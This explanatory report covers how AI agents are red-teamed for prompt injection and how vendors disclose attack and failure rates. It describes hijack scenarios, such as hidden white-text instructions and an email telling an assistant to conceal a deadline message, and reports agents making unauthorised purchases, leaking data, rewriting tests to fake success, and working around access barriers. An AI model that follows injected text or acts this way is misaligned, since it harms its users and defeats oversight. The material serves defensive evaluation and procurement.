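# Published red-teaming results for AI agents: what vendors disclose and how buyers can use it

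## AI agents, red-teaming and the documents vendors publish

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools such as a web browser, a code terminal or an email account. It can book a flight, edit a file or send a reply itself, whereas a chatbot leaves those steps to the user. Agents read web pages, documents and messages that strangers wrote, and then act with their user's permissions. The companies that build them therefore test how often an outsider can hijack them, and how often they do damage with no outsider involved.

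Some of these companies publish the results in detail, some publish a single score, and most publish nothing. That leaves open what developers should publish, what motivates them to publish it, and how a company that buys an agent can use the figures.

### What makes an agent different

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, counts any system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for a user (*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, 2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, used a stricter definition. A system had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change something outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. An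 assistant that reads an inbox, drafts purchase orders and sends them meets these criteria, while a chatbot that looks up the weather does not.

An agent can cause harm directly, while a chatbot usually does so through a person who runs the bad code or follows the bad advice, and who has a chance to notice the problem first. Staufer and colleagues found two browser agents that gave users no easy way to intervene while a task was under way.

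Agents also differ in their surface, which is the setting where an agent acts and where someone can attack it. The main surfaces are the browser, coding, computer use (where the agent operates a whole desktop by mouse and keyboard) and connected tools such as email or a customer database. A browser agent can encounter anything on the open web, while a coding agent mostly reads other people's code and documentation, so the same model can face quite different attackers on these two surfaces.

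### Instructions hidden in content

Suppose a purchasing department has an AI assistant that summarizes supplier emails. One supplier ends its email with an instruction, in white text, for any AI reading it to list that supplier first and call its prices the best on offer. The staff don't see the instruction, but the assistant follows it and puts that supplier at the top of the summary.

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the instructions in, as when an employee tells a company's assistant to forget its setup and write limericks. Direct attempts overlap with what developers call jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Indirect injection is usually the greater worry for a company deploying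 an agent, because the attacker doesn't need an account, only a way to put text where the agent will read it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the weakness by comparing it with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that by keeping commands separate from the user's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training can make a model favour some parts of the stream, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever completely eliminate the weakness, and he tells readers to beware of products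 that promise to "stop" prompt injection.

Companies can constrain the agent from outside. The Frontier Model Forum describes one design, CaMeL, which turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text in an email cannot change the agent's plan. Such tight limits tend to make an agent less useful, and many of the defences in use only lower the odds of a successful attack. For most agents, then, the sensible questions are how often attacks succeed and how much damage a successful one does.

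In the purchasing example, the only damage is a misleading summary. If the assistant could also read the contracts folder and send mail, a similar hidden line could make it forward last year's prices to a competitor. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The Frontier Model Forum cites a proposal that no agent should have all three at once, and says it may suit higher-risk uses. It also warns that injected instructions can stay in an agent's memory and resurface in later tasks.

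### Failures with nobody attacking

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. It might place an order when the user only wanted a price comparison, or delete the wrong folder when asked to free up disk space. A coding agent that cannot get a program to pass its tests may cheat by rewriting the tests and reporting success.

Developers now test agents for unsafe behaviour before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls among the behaviours the company looked for in realistic browsing and office settings. OpenAI found Astra "significantly less likely" to do such things than the previous model. The overview gives no rate for that comparison, so a buyer cannot tell from it how often either model misbehaves. It refers readers to the full system card for more.

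Users may also try to cause harm themselves. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos 5.1 model grouped several kinds of test under the heading "agentic safety". Some covered people misusing coding and computer-use agents, and others covered resistance to prompt injection. Buyers should consider these results separately, because a model that reliably refuses a criminal's request may still follow instructions hidden in white text in an email when the user's own request is innocent.

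### Red-teaming and safeguards

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to test it, using people, software or both. OpenAI continuously red-teams the agent in its Atlas browser, and *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes the aim as finding new attacks internally before they appear in the wild. Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker achieved their goal. Failure rate is a broader term for the share of test runs in which the agent did something harmful or unauthorised, with or without an attacker.

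An attack success rate of 1% applies only when somebody attacks the agent. A company will see none of these failures if its agent is never attacked, but many if the agent faces thousands of attempts. A 1% rate of unprompted failure, by contrast, applies to everyday use, as long as that use resembles the test.

Either figure also depends on the safeguards, the protections that a developer or vendor adds around the model. Some safeguards estimate whether text is an attack, such as a classifier that scans incoming text, and will miss a few attacks. Others are fixed limits, such as a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for the agent to work in) or a rule that the agent can email only approved addresses. Clever wording alone does not lift a fixed limit. Many agents also ask the user to confirm a purchase or a deletion, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that some users click through without paying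 attention. A developer can test a model with its safeguards on or off, so readers need to know which setup produced the figure.

### Developer, agent vendor and buyer

Up to three companies are involved in deploying an agent. The developer trains the model, the agent vendor sells an agent built on it, and the buyer is the enterprise that deploys the agent. The developer and vendor are sometimes the same company, as with OpenAI and its ChatGPT Agent, but more often they are different. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, regardless of which company sold them.

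| | Controls | Often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training, and the safeguards it supplies with the model | Which tools and data a particular deployment connects to the model |
| Agent vendor | The software that plans steps and calls tools, the default permissions, any added safeguards | The inside of another company's model; everything its customers will use the agent for |
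| Buyer | Which data the agent reaches, which actions need approval, who uses it | How the model behaves under attack, unless someone publishes or shares the tests |

HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, shows how a vendor and its customer can each see only part of how an agent will behave. Breeze runs on OpenAI models and selects the model automatically. HubSpot supplies templates and the software that runs them, while the customer fills in the templates and decides which actions need a person's approval. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and that the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. A customer who wanted to read OpenAI's own test results would first have to find out which model Breeze was using. No company in the chain controls what the agent receives from outside sources such as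 websites, third-party tools and suppliers' emails.

The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility, in which developers work to make the model resist attack, deployers limit and monitor what the agent can reach, and users decide how much to trust it with. Staufer and colleagues describe much the same arrangement more critically, as one in which no single party is clearly accountable for the result. They warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers. The warning seems right, because a developer may have tested a model against thousands of poisoned web pages but never with an inbox that has a contracts folder attached.

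### What each document is for

A buyer who asks for evidence may receive any of several kinds of document with different contents. A model card describes the purpose, performance and limitations of a model on its own. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that this is too little for a company that builds on the model or adopts a product containing it, because the risk depends on the system around the model. A system card reports a developer's tests of a model or product at release. It is the first place to look for hijack rates, though the developer may not publish them.

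Model cards date from 2018. In February 2022 Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues proposed system cards in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022) to show how the parts of a whole product fit together, and their employer, Meta, published a first one on how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Meta was already worried, in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), that too much detail could help attackers. OpenAI used the name for its image generator DALL·E 2 later that year and for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed, according to Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard*. Over time the contents moved from explanation towards testing. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) already defines a system card as covering intended uses, limitations and red-teaming results, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) covers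 work with outside expert red-teamers. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, and the blog review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives that length as a reason for skipping parts of it. Despite the name, most system cards now describe a model rather than a finished agent, and only four of the 30 agents in the 2025 survey had their own card.

A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is voluntary. It deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, so it is not a useful source for how likely a purchasing assistant is to be hijacked.

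In a risk report, a developer argues from its tests and safeguards to a judgement about overall risk. Anthropic introduced these reports in February 2026. The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages and covers three threats, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders sometimes check the reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw unpublished material for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Such an exchange gives buyers useful information about how a developer reasons and responds to criticism, but it doesn't give them a failure rate for an agent.

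In a commissioned test, a vendor pays an outside firm to attack its product. The buyer may receive a full report or a single sentence. HubSpot discloses that a security firm tested Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the method nor the results. A developer can also report its score on a test that an outside firm designed. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

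A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI writes in *Understanding prompt injections* that its bounty covers new prompt injection techniques. Eighteen of the 30 surveyed agents had a bounty or another channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Bounties help vendors find and fix flaws, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed, because nobody counts the failed attempts.

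Buyers of business software will also see compliance certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which concern how a company manages the security of its systems and data. Staufer and colleagues found that vendors of enterprise agents mostly define safety in these terms. The certificates don't measure how often hidden instructions in an email, such as a line of white text, will redirect the assistant.

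## How an agent's failure rate is measured

To measure how often an agent fails, testers give it a task in a staged environment and check whether it does anything harmful. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times and report the share of runs in which it did. Before starting, they have to choose the harm, the attack surface, the scenarios, the attacker, the number of attempts, what counts as a successful attack, and whether to leave the safeguards on. Any of these choices can change the result, some by a factor of ten or more, and a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone what the testers chose.

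### Harm, surface and scenarios

Agents resist some hidden instructions better than others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The attackers had five goals. The mildest was to make the agent send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to make it email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by goal. The file theft rarely worked, while attackers often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, which can enable many further attacks. Testers could lower the average just by adding more ransom attacks, so the rate for the particular harm a buyer fears is more useful.

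The failure rate also depends on the surface, though no surface is always the weakest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives results from a week in which outside experts attacked several models for prize money. Against the older Sonnet 4.6, 3.3% of attempts succeeded in coding, 0.83% with connected tools and 0.45% in computer use. Each surface had only three or four scenarios, so part of the difference may come from the choice of scenarios.

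A scenario consists of an ordinary task for the agent, a place where an attacker can put text, a harmful action the attacker wants, and a way to check whether that action happened. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that used 41 scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

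Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice. The bound doesn't cover attackers who can reply to the agent over several turns, which the competition did not allow.

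Testers also have to decide whether to allow scenarios that the model was trained on, since a low failure rate on those may only show that the model learned them. Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on 129 browser scenarios that never appeared in training. An outside tester can also keep the scenarios from the developer, but then the developer has trouble explaining a bad result. Gray Swan did this with its Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 within 100 attempts 21.7% of the time with extended thinking (a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting) and 14.8% of the time without it. Anthropic could not work out why extended thinking made the result worse, because it could not see the scenarios or the model's responses.

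An agent can pass a test without encountering the attack, for example because it gives up early or opens a different page. In its browser test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted only the injections that the model viewed, so failing to reach an attack did not count as resisting it.

### The attacker

Testers can run a fixed list of known attacks against every model at little cost, but developers have usually seen those attacks and trained against them. When CAISI tried existing attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best one succeeded 11% of the time. Its staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, using one set of tasks to develop them and another to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent.

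An adaptive attacker can also be software. Gray Swan sells one, Shade, which combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human red-teamers to improve its attacks. The measured failure rate depends heavily on the version of the software. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in computer use, without safeguards or extended thinking, against an older Shade attacker and a stronger replacement. The older one succeeded on 0.29% of single attempts, and the newer one on 20%.

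Human attackers bring ideas that software lacks. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than Shade's, but they are hard to compare because contestants were free to experiment, every failed attempt counted, and a few skilled people had an outsized influence on the results.

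Gray Swan ran a live bounty, with prize money, for attacks on current models, including Sonnet 5. It recorded failed attempts as well as successful ones, unlike an ordinary bug bounty, so Anthropic could report that 0.19% of attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model. This limit probably lowers the rate, because nobody could add to the successes by repeating an attack that had already worked.

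### Attempts, successes and safeguards

A language model can respond differently to the same text, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by trying again. When CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Extra attempts are informative only if they differ from each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, describes a test in which they hardly differed. The researchers sent the same text a hundred times to a model with its randomness turned off, so the answers varied only through small irregularities in how the server batched the requests. They recommend that testers always report the number of distinct responses, which takes one line and would reveal this lack of variation.

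In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it passed two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final reply kept the attack hidden from the user. An attack that made the agent hide the deadline email would not have counted if the agent's summary disclosed that it had done so. Buyers who worry about the harmful action whether or not the user notices it should expect a higher rate than the published one.

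The failure rate depends just as much on the denominator. Contestants in the competition made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The researchers report the share of attempts.

Automated judges also make mistakes, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect. If *t* is the true success rate, *h* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

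reported rate = *h* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*).

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the language model judging them catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 2% of the failed attacks. The reported rate will be about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and most of the recorded successes will be false alarms. This distortion grows as the true rate falls, so when rates are close to zero, a mechanical check, such as whether the email left the outbox, is more reliable than a language model's judgment.

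Safeguards can greatly change an agent's measured failure rate. In the browser test that Anthropic reported alongside Sonnet 5, attackers beat Claude Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios with safeguards off and in none with them on. The first figure describes the model, and the second describes a product that includes those particular safeguards. If a vendor builds its own browser agent on the same model without them, the agent's failure rate may be much closer to the first figure.

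An attack success rate doesn't count the false alarms that safeguards raise, so on its own it can make a reasonable change look like a step backwards. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced one set of safeguards with another that let attacks through in three of 389 browser scenarios (0.77%) instead of one (0.26%), a difference that could easily be chance. The new set raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic, which gave Anthropic a good reason to switch.

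### Three kinds of rate

Testers can summarize the same results in three ways:

- The **rate per attempt** is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts.
- The **rate per scenario** is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, divided by all scenarios.
- The **rate within *k* attempts** is the chance that an attacker who gets *k* tries at a scenario succeeds at least once, averaged over the scenarios.

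In the browser test of Opus 4.6, the attacker had 10 attempts at each of the 389 scenarios. With extended thinking on and safeguards off, it succeeded in 0.29% of attempts and in 2.06% of scenarios (8 of 389). The rate per scenario is higher because it counts a scenario if any of the 10 attempts succeeded. That rate would have been higher still with 50 attempts per scenario, so a rate per scenario means little unless the developer also gives the number of attempts.

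Testers who keep all their results can calculate the rate for smaller values of *k* without rerunning any tests. If a scenario has *s* successes in *n* recorded attempts, the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from those *n* include at least one success is 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one success in 10 attempts, an attacker limited to five attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding.

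*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter measure of jailbreaks that counts an attack only if all *k* attempts succeed. An attack that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries but only a 12.5% chance of succeeding in all three. The stricter measure is useful for judging how reliable an attack is. For a company defending an agent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is usually more useful, because a single success may be enough to lose a folder of contracts.

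### From one attempt to many

Developers often publish only a rate for a single attempt, and readers may want to know what a persistent attacker could do. If an attack has probability *p* of working on each attempt, it has probability 1 − *p* of failing. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. Repetition can rival clever techniques. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to the chatbot model Llama 2, 50 times each, at a high randomness setting and without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as harmful.

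The formula assumes that *p* is the same on every attempt and that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others. It can give badly wrong results when *p* is an average over many scenarios.

The computer-use results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how wrong. Anthropic published them on 5 February 2026, according to VentureBeat, and newer models have since replaced this one, but few developers have given figures that allow the comparison. These are the rates for the stronger Shade attacker, with extended thinking on:

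| | Within 1 attempt | Within 200 attempts | Formula's prediction for 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 17.8% | 78.6% | 86% |
| Safeguards on | 9.7% | 57.1% | 64% |

With safeguards off, the formula predicts that the attacker will succeed in 86% of scenarios by the tenth attempt and in nearly all of them by the 200th. The attacker actually succeeded in only 78.6% after 200 attempts, even though Shade refines its attacks as it goes, which should make later attempts more likely to work than the formula assumes. The most likely explanation is that the weakness is concentrated in some scenarios, which were breached quickly and raised the average, while others withstood all 200 attempts.

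The percentages are consistent with a test of 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gave for its computer-use test of Sonnet 5 in June. If so, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with safeguards off and 8 with them on. One scenario more or less would change the rate by about seven points, so the decimal places mean little.

Two agents can have the same 10% failure rate per attempt but very different rates over repeated attempts. If the first agent has a 10% chance of falling for an attack in every scenario, its failure rate after 10 attempts is about 65%. If the second always falls for the attack in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest, its rate stays at 10% however many attempts the attacker makes. The second agent's owner could fix most of the problem by finding out what that one scenario has in common with the company's own use, whereas the first agent's owner would have to limit how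 many attempts an attacker gets.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better way to predict how repeated attempts raise an attacker's success rate. They assume that the chance of success on each attempt varies from case to case according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and fit the curve to a moderate number of attempts per case. For large numbers of attempts, the share of cases in which no attempt has succeeded then shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of attempts per case and α comes from the fitted curve. If attacks have succeeded in half the cases after 100 attempts each and α is 0.4, they will have succeeded in about 80% after 1,000.

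In tests on chatbot jailbreaks, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their predictions missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline method. They also found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. An agent with a lower one-attempt failure rate will therefore not necessarily hold out longer under repeated attacks. Feng and colleagues did not test agents, and they warn that a fitted curve applies only to the cases, attacker and judge that produced it.

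A buyer who has only a one-attempt average can still use the simple formula to calculate an upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who makes independent attempts without learning. Variation between scenarios can only put the true rate below that limit. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed it.

### What a result of zero allows

Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in most computer-use scenarios, but their success rate in Anthropic's coding test was 0%, even after 200 attempts per scenario with safeguards off. This result doesn't prove that the model can't be hijacked while it writes code.

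If an agent has no failures in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This statistical rule of thumb follows from the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* for an agent with a true failure rate of *p*. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*. Zero failures in 100 trials are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

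Deciding what counts as a trial is harder. Anthropic's later coding test had 40 scenarios, and the February percentages for other models are also consistent with that number. If every attempt counts as a trial, 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each give 8,000 trials and a bound of 3/8,000, or less than 0.04%. But the 200 attempts on one scenario share the same task, files and hiding place for the attack. If the model happens to be strong on that scenario, it will probably resist all 200, and the last 199 will add little evidence about how it would do on others. For a claim about new scenarios, *n* is therefore 40, and the bound is 3/40, or 7.5% of scenarios.

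The same arithmetic applies to Sonnet 5, which had no failures in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on. Ten attempts at each scenario make 1,290 attempts, but the upper bound on the failure rate in new scenarios depends on the number of scenarios, so it is 3/129, or about 2.3%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no failures across 129 scenarios for a later model. That is an excellent result, but an attack could still work in one scenario out of 50.

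Even this bound holds only for scenarios like those tested and for attackers of the same strength. The older Shade attacker had a 0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in computer use with extended thinking on. Gray Swan then built the stronger version, which succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. No statistical formula could have predicted this from the 0% result, because the uncertainty came from the attacker rather than the sample.

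### Failures without an attacker

When nobody is attacking the agent, testers have to build the opportunity for a mistake into the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such tests for office work. OpenAI gave the model tasks in realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, easily confused files or accounts, and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI then counted how often the model caused an outcome such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

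It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default. The table shows the share of bad outcomes for Astra and for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
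| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the rates for single harms are higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated each one using only the tasks where that harm could occur.

The new model made far more difference than the policy did, since Astra without the policy failed less often than Sol with it. The policy more than halved Sol's failures, mainly by stopping purchases, but it hardly changed Astra's overall rate and did not reduce Astra's rate of data exfiltration at all. One plausible reason is that an agent can ask for approval only if it recognizes that it is about to do something risky, and an agent that attaches the wrong file by mistake does not. OpenAI does not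 give the number of runs with these rates, so the gap between 3.4% and 3.0% may be due to chance.

The 3.0% comes from workplace tests that OpenAI calls "intentionally adversarial", meaning that it designed the tasks to invite mistakes, so the figure does not imply three bad outcomes in every hundred ordinary tasks. OpenAI is more explicit about the limits of other tests in the same document. It says that error rates on its difficult user requests are "not representative of average production traffic", and it does not expect results from its test for dishonest reports by coding agents to match real use. The same reasoning applies to the workplace tests, which are good evidence that Astra is safer than Sol on the same hard tasks but weak evidence of how often either will go wrong in a particular office.

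Where a test starts can matter just as much. In another of OpenAI's tests, each run began just after the agent had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In a company where agents rarely meet barriers, they would look for a way around one in a far smaller share of all tasks.

OpenAI came closer to everyday conditions by simulating how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about 53% fewer of the more serious misbehaviour flags than Sol. OpenAI describes such behaviour as very rare overall, and cautions that work inside the company differs from work outside. The tasks were also all engineering work, so the results provide little evidence of how Astra would handle a purchasing department's orders.

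## What developers publish about their agents

Most of the failure rates described so far come from Anthropic and OpenAI, because few other companies that sell agents publish any. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the best evidence of how few, but it stops at the end of 2025 and records whether a company disclosed something, not how useful the disclosure was. Buyers have to read the developers' own documents to judge that. These documents grew a great deal in 2026, and two from the same developer sometimes give different figures for the same model.

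### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues used language-model searches to find 95 candidates and kept the 30 that met three sets of criteria. First, a system had to meet the definition of an agent given earlier. Second, it had to be significant, which could mean at least 10,000 Google searches, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Third, it had to be a general-purpose product that anyone could obtain and use without programming. The researchers excluded GitHub Copilot because it is only a coding tool, but included Claude Code because it can do other kinds of work by writing code. The final list had 12 chat agents, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise agents, which are platforms for automating business tasks.

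Seven of the researchers then recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, and a second person checked every entry. They relied on public documents, demos and correspondence with the companies, and ran no tests themselves. They recorded facts about the agent, not the underlying model, so even a long system card for a model did not fill in missing entries for a product built on it. "None found" in the index means the researchers found nothing public, though the company may have tested the agent privately. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

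Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluations, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across 30 agents. This total is a rough measure, because a blank under known incidents may only mean that nothing has gone wrong in public. Staufer and colleagues found incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, so up to 22 of the 135 blanks could be harmless in this way.

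The counts for individual fields are more useful to a buyer. Companies disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document such testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The other four are presumably like Breeze, for which HubSpot mentions an outside test but doesn't give its method or results.

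The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count depends on what qualifies as a card for an agent, since a case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated one. Disclosure was little better for the agents that work with the least supervision. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the 30 agents operated at "frontier levels of autonomy", and companies disclosed safety evaluations of agentic behaviour for only four of those 13.

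Among chat agents, 44% of safety entries were empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 66% for enterprise agents. The figure for browser agents is worrying because they read pages from the open web, and researchers had already reported prompt injection vulnerabilities in two of the five browser agents. In one of these, Perplexity's Comet, security researchers showed in 2025 that the agent could follow commands in the text of a malicious page, and that specially written web addresses could extract data from services connected to it. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety results for Comet itself and no third-party tests.

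Five of the agents came from companies incorporated in China. Of these companies, only Z.ai published a safety framework or said which compliance standards it met. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi agent, and Manus, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, each disclosed information in one of eight safety fields. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight. Two native Chinese speakers looked for safety frameworks published only in Mandarin, so language alone probably doesn't explain the gap. However, Staufer and colleagues caution that a company may comply with a standard without saying so publicly.

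### Anthropic

Anthropic's 244-page system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026, reported prompt injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and the browser. VentureBeat compared it with the disclosures of OpenAI, Google and Meta that spring and found that Anthropic had published the highest attack success rates of the four. VentureBeat also judged Anthropic's results the most useful, because no other company gave a comparable figure.

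Attacks succeeded most often in the browser. Professional red-teamers made 10 attempts at each of 129 unseen scenarios. With extended thinking on and safeguards off, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, down from 50.7% against the older Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards on, the rate fell to 0.5%. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% figure applies to Anthropic's own products, the Claude in Chrome extension and the Cowork desktop agent. A company that builds a browser agent on Anthropic's API gets the model without those safeguards, so 31.5% is the more relevant starting point for its customers.

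Two months later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, again put Opus 4.8 at 31.5% without safeguards, but at 0.08% with them instead of the earlier 0.5%. In a test of 1,290 attempts, 0.5% is six or seven successes and 0.08% is one. The figures probably differ because the July one is for auto mode, which Anthropic calls its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines probes, which scan what a tool returns for hidden instructions, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Each percentage is correct for its own setup, so a vendor that quotes one should say which setup it applies to.

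These rates are from the July card, per attempt and per scenario, with extended thinking enabled. "On" means probes alone for coding and computer use, and auto mode for the browser.

| | Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, on | Opus 5, off | Opus 5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (200 attempts per scenario) | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use (200 attempts) | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
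| Browser (10 attempts) | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 is clearly harder to hijack than its predecessor, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. In coding without safeguards, the share of successful attempts fell to about a twelfth, while the number of scenarios breached fell only from 23 to 13. An attacker with 200 tries could still succeed in a third of the coding scenarios. In computer use, all the successes against Opus 5 came from a single scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts worked.

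The coding result may also overstate the newer model's resistance to attack. Gray Swan's Shade attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic then ran it on Opus 5. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. In the computer-use tests, Anthropic had Shade optimize its attacks directly against the test cases.

Extended thinking made an unprotected Opus 4.8 harder to attack in coding but easier to attack in the browser. Turning it off raised the attack success rate in coding from 7.03% to 17.44%, and attackers then breached 38 of the 40 scenarios. In the browser, turning it off lowered the rate from 31.5% to 17.8%. Buyers therefore need the figure for the thinking setting their own agent will use, and Anthropic publishes both for its Opus models.

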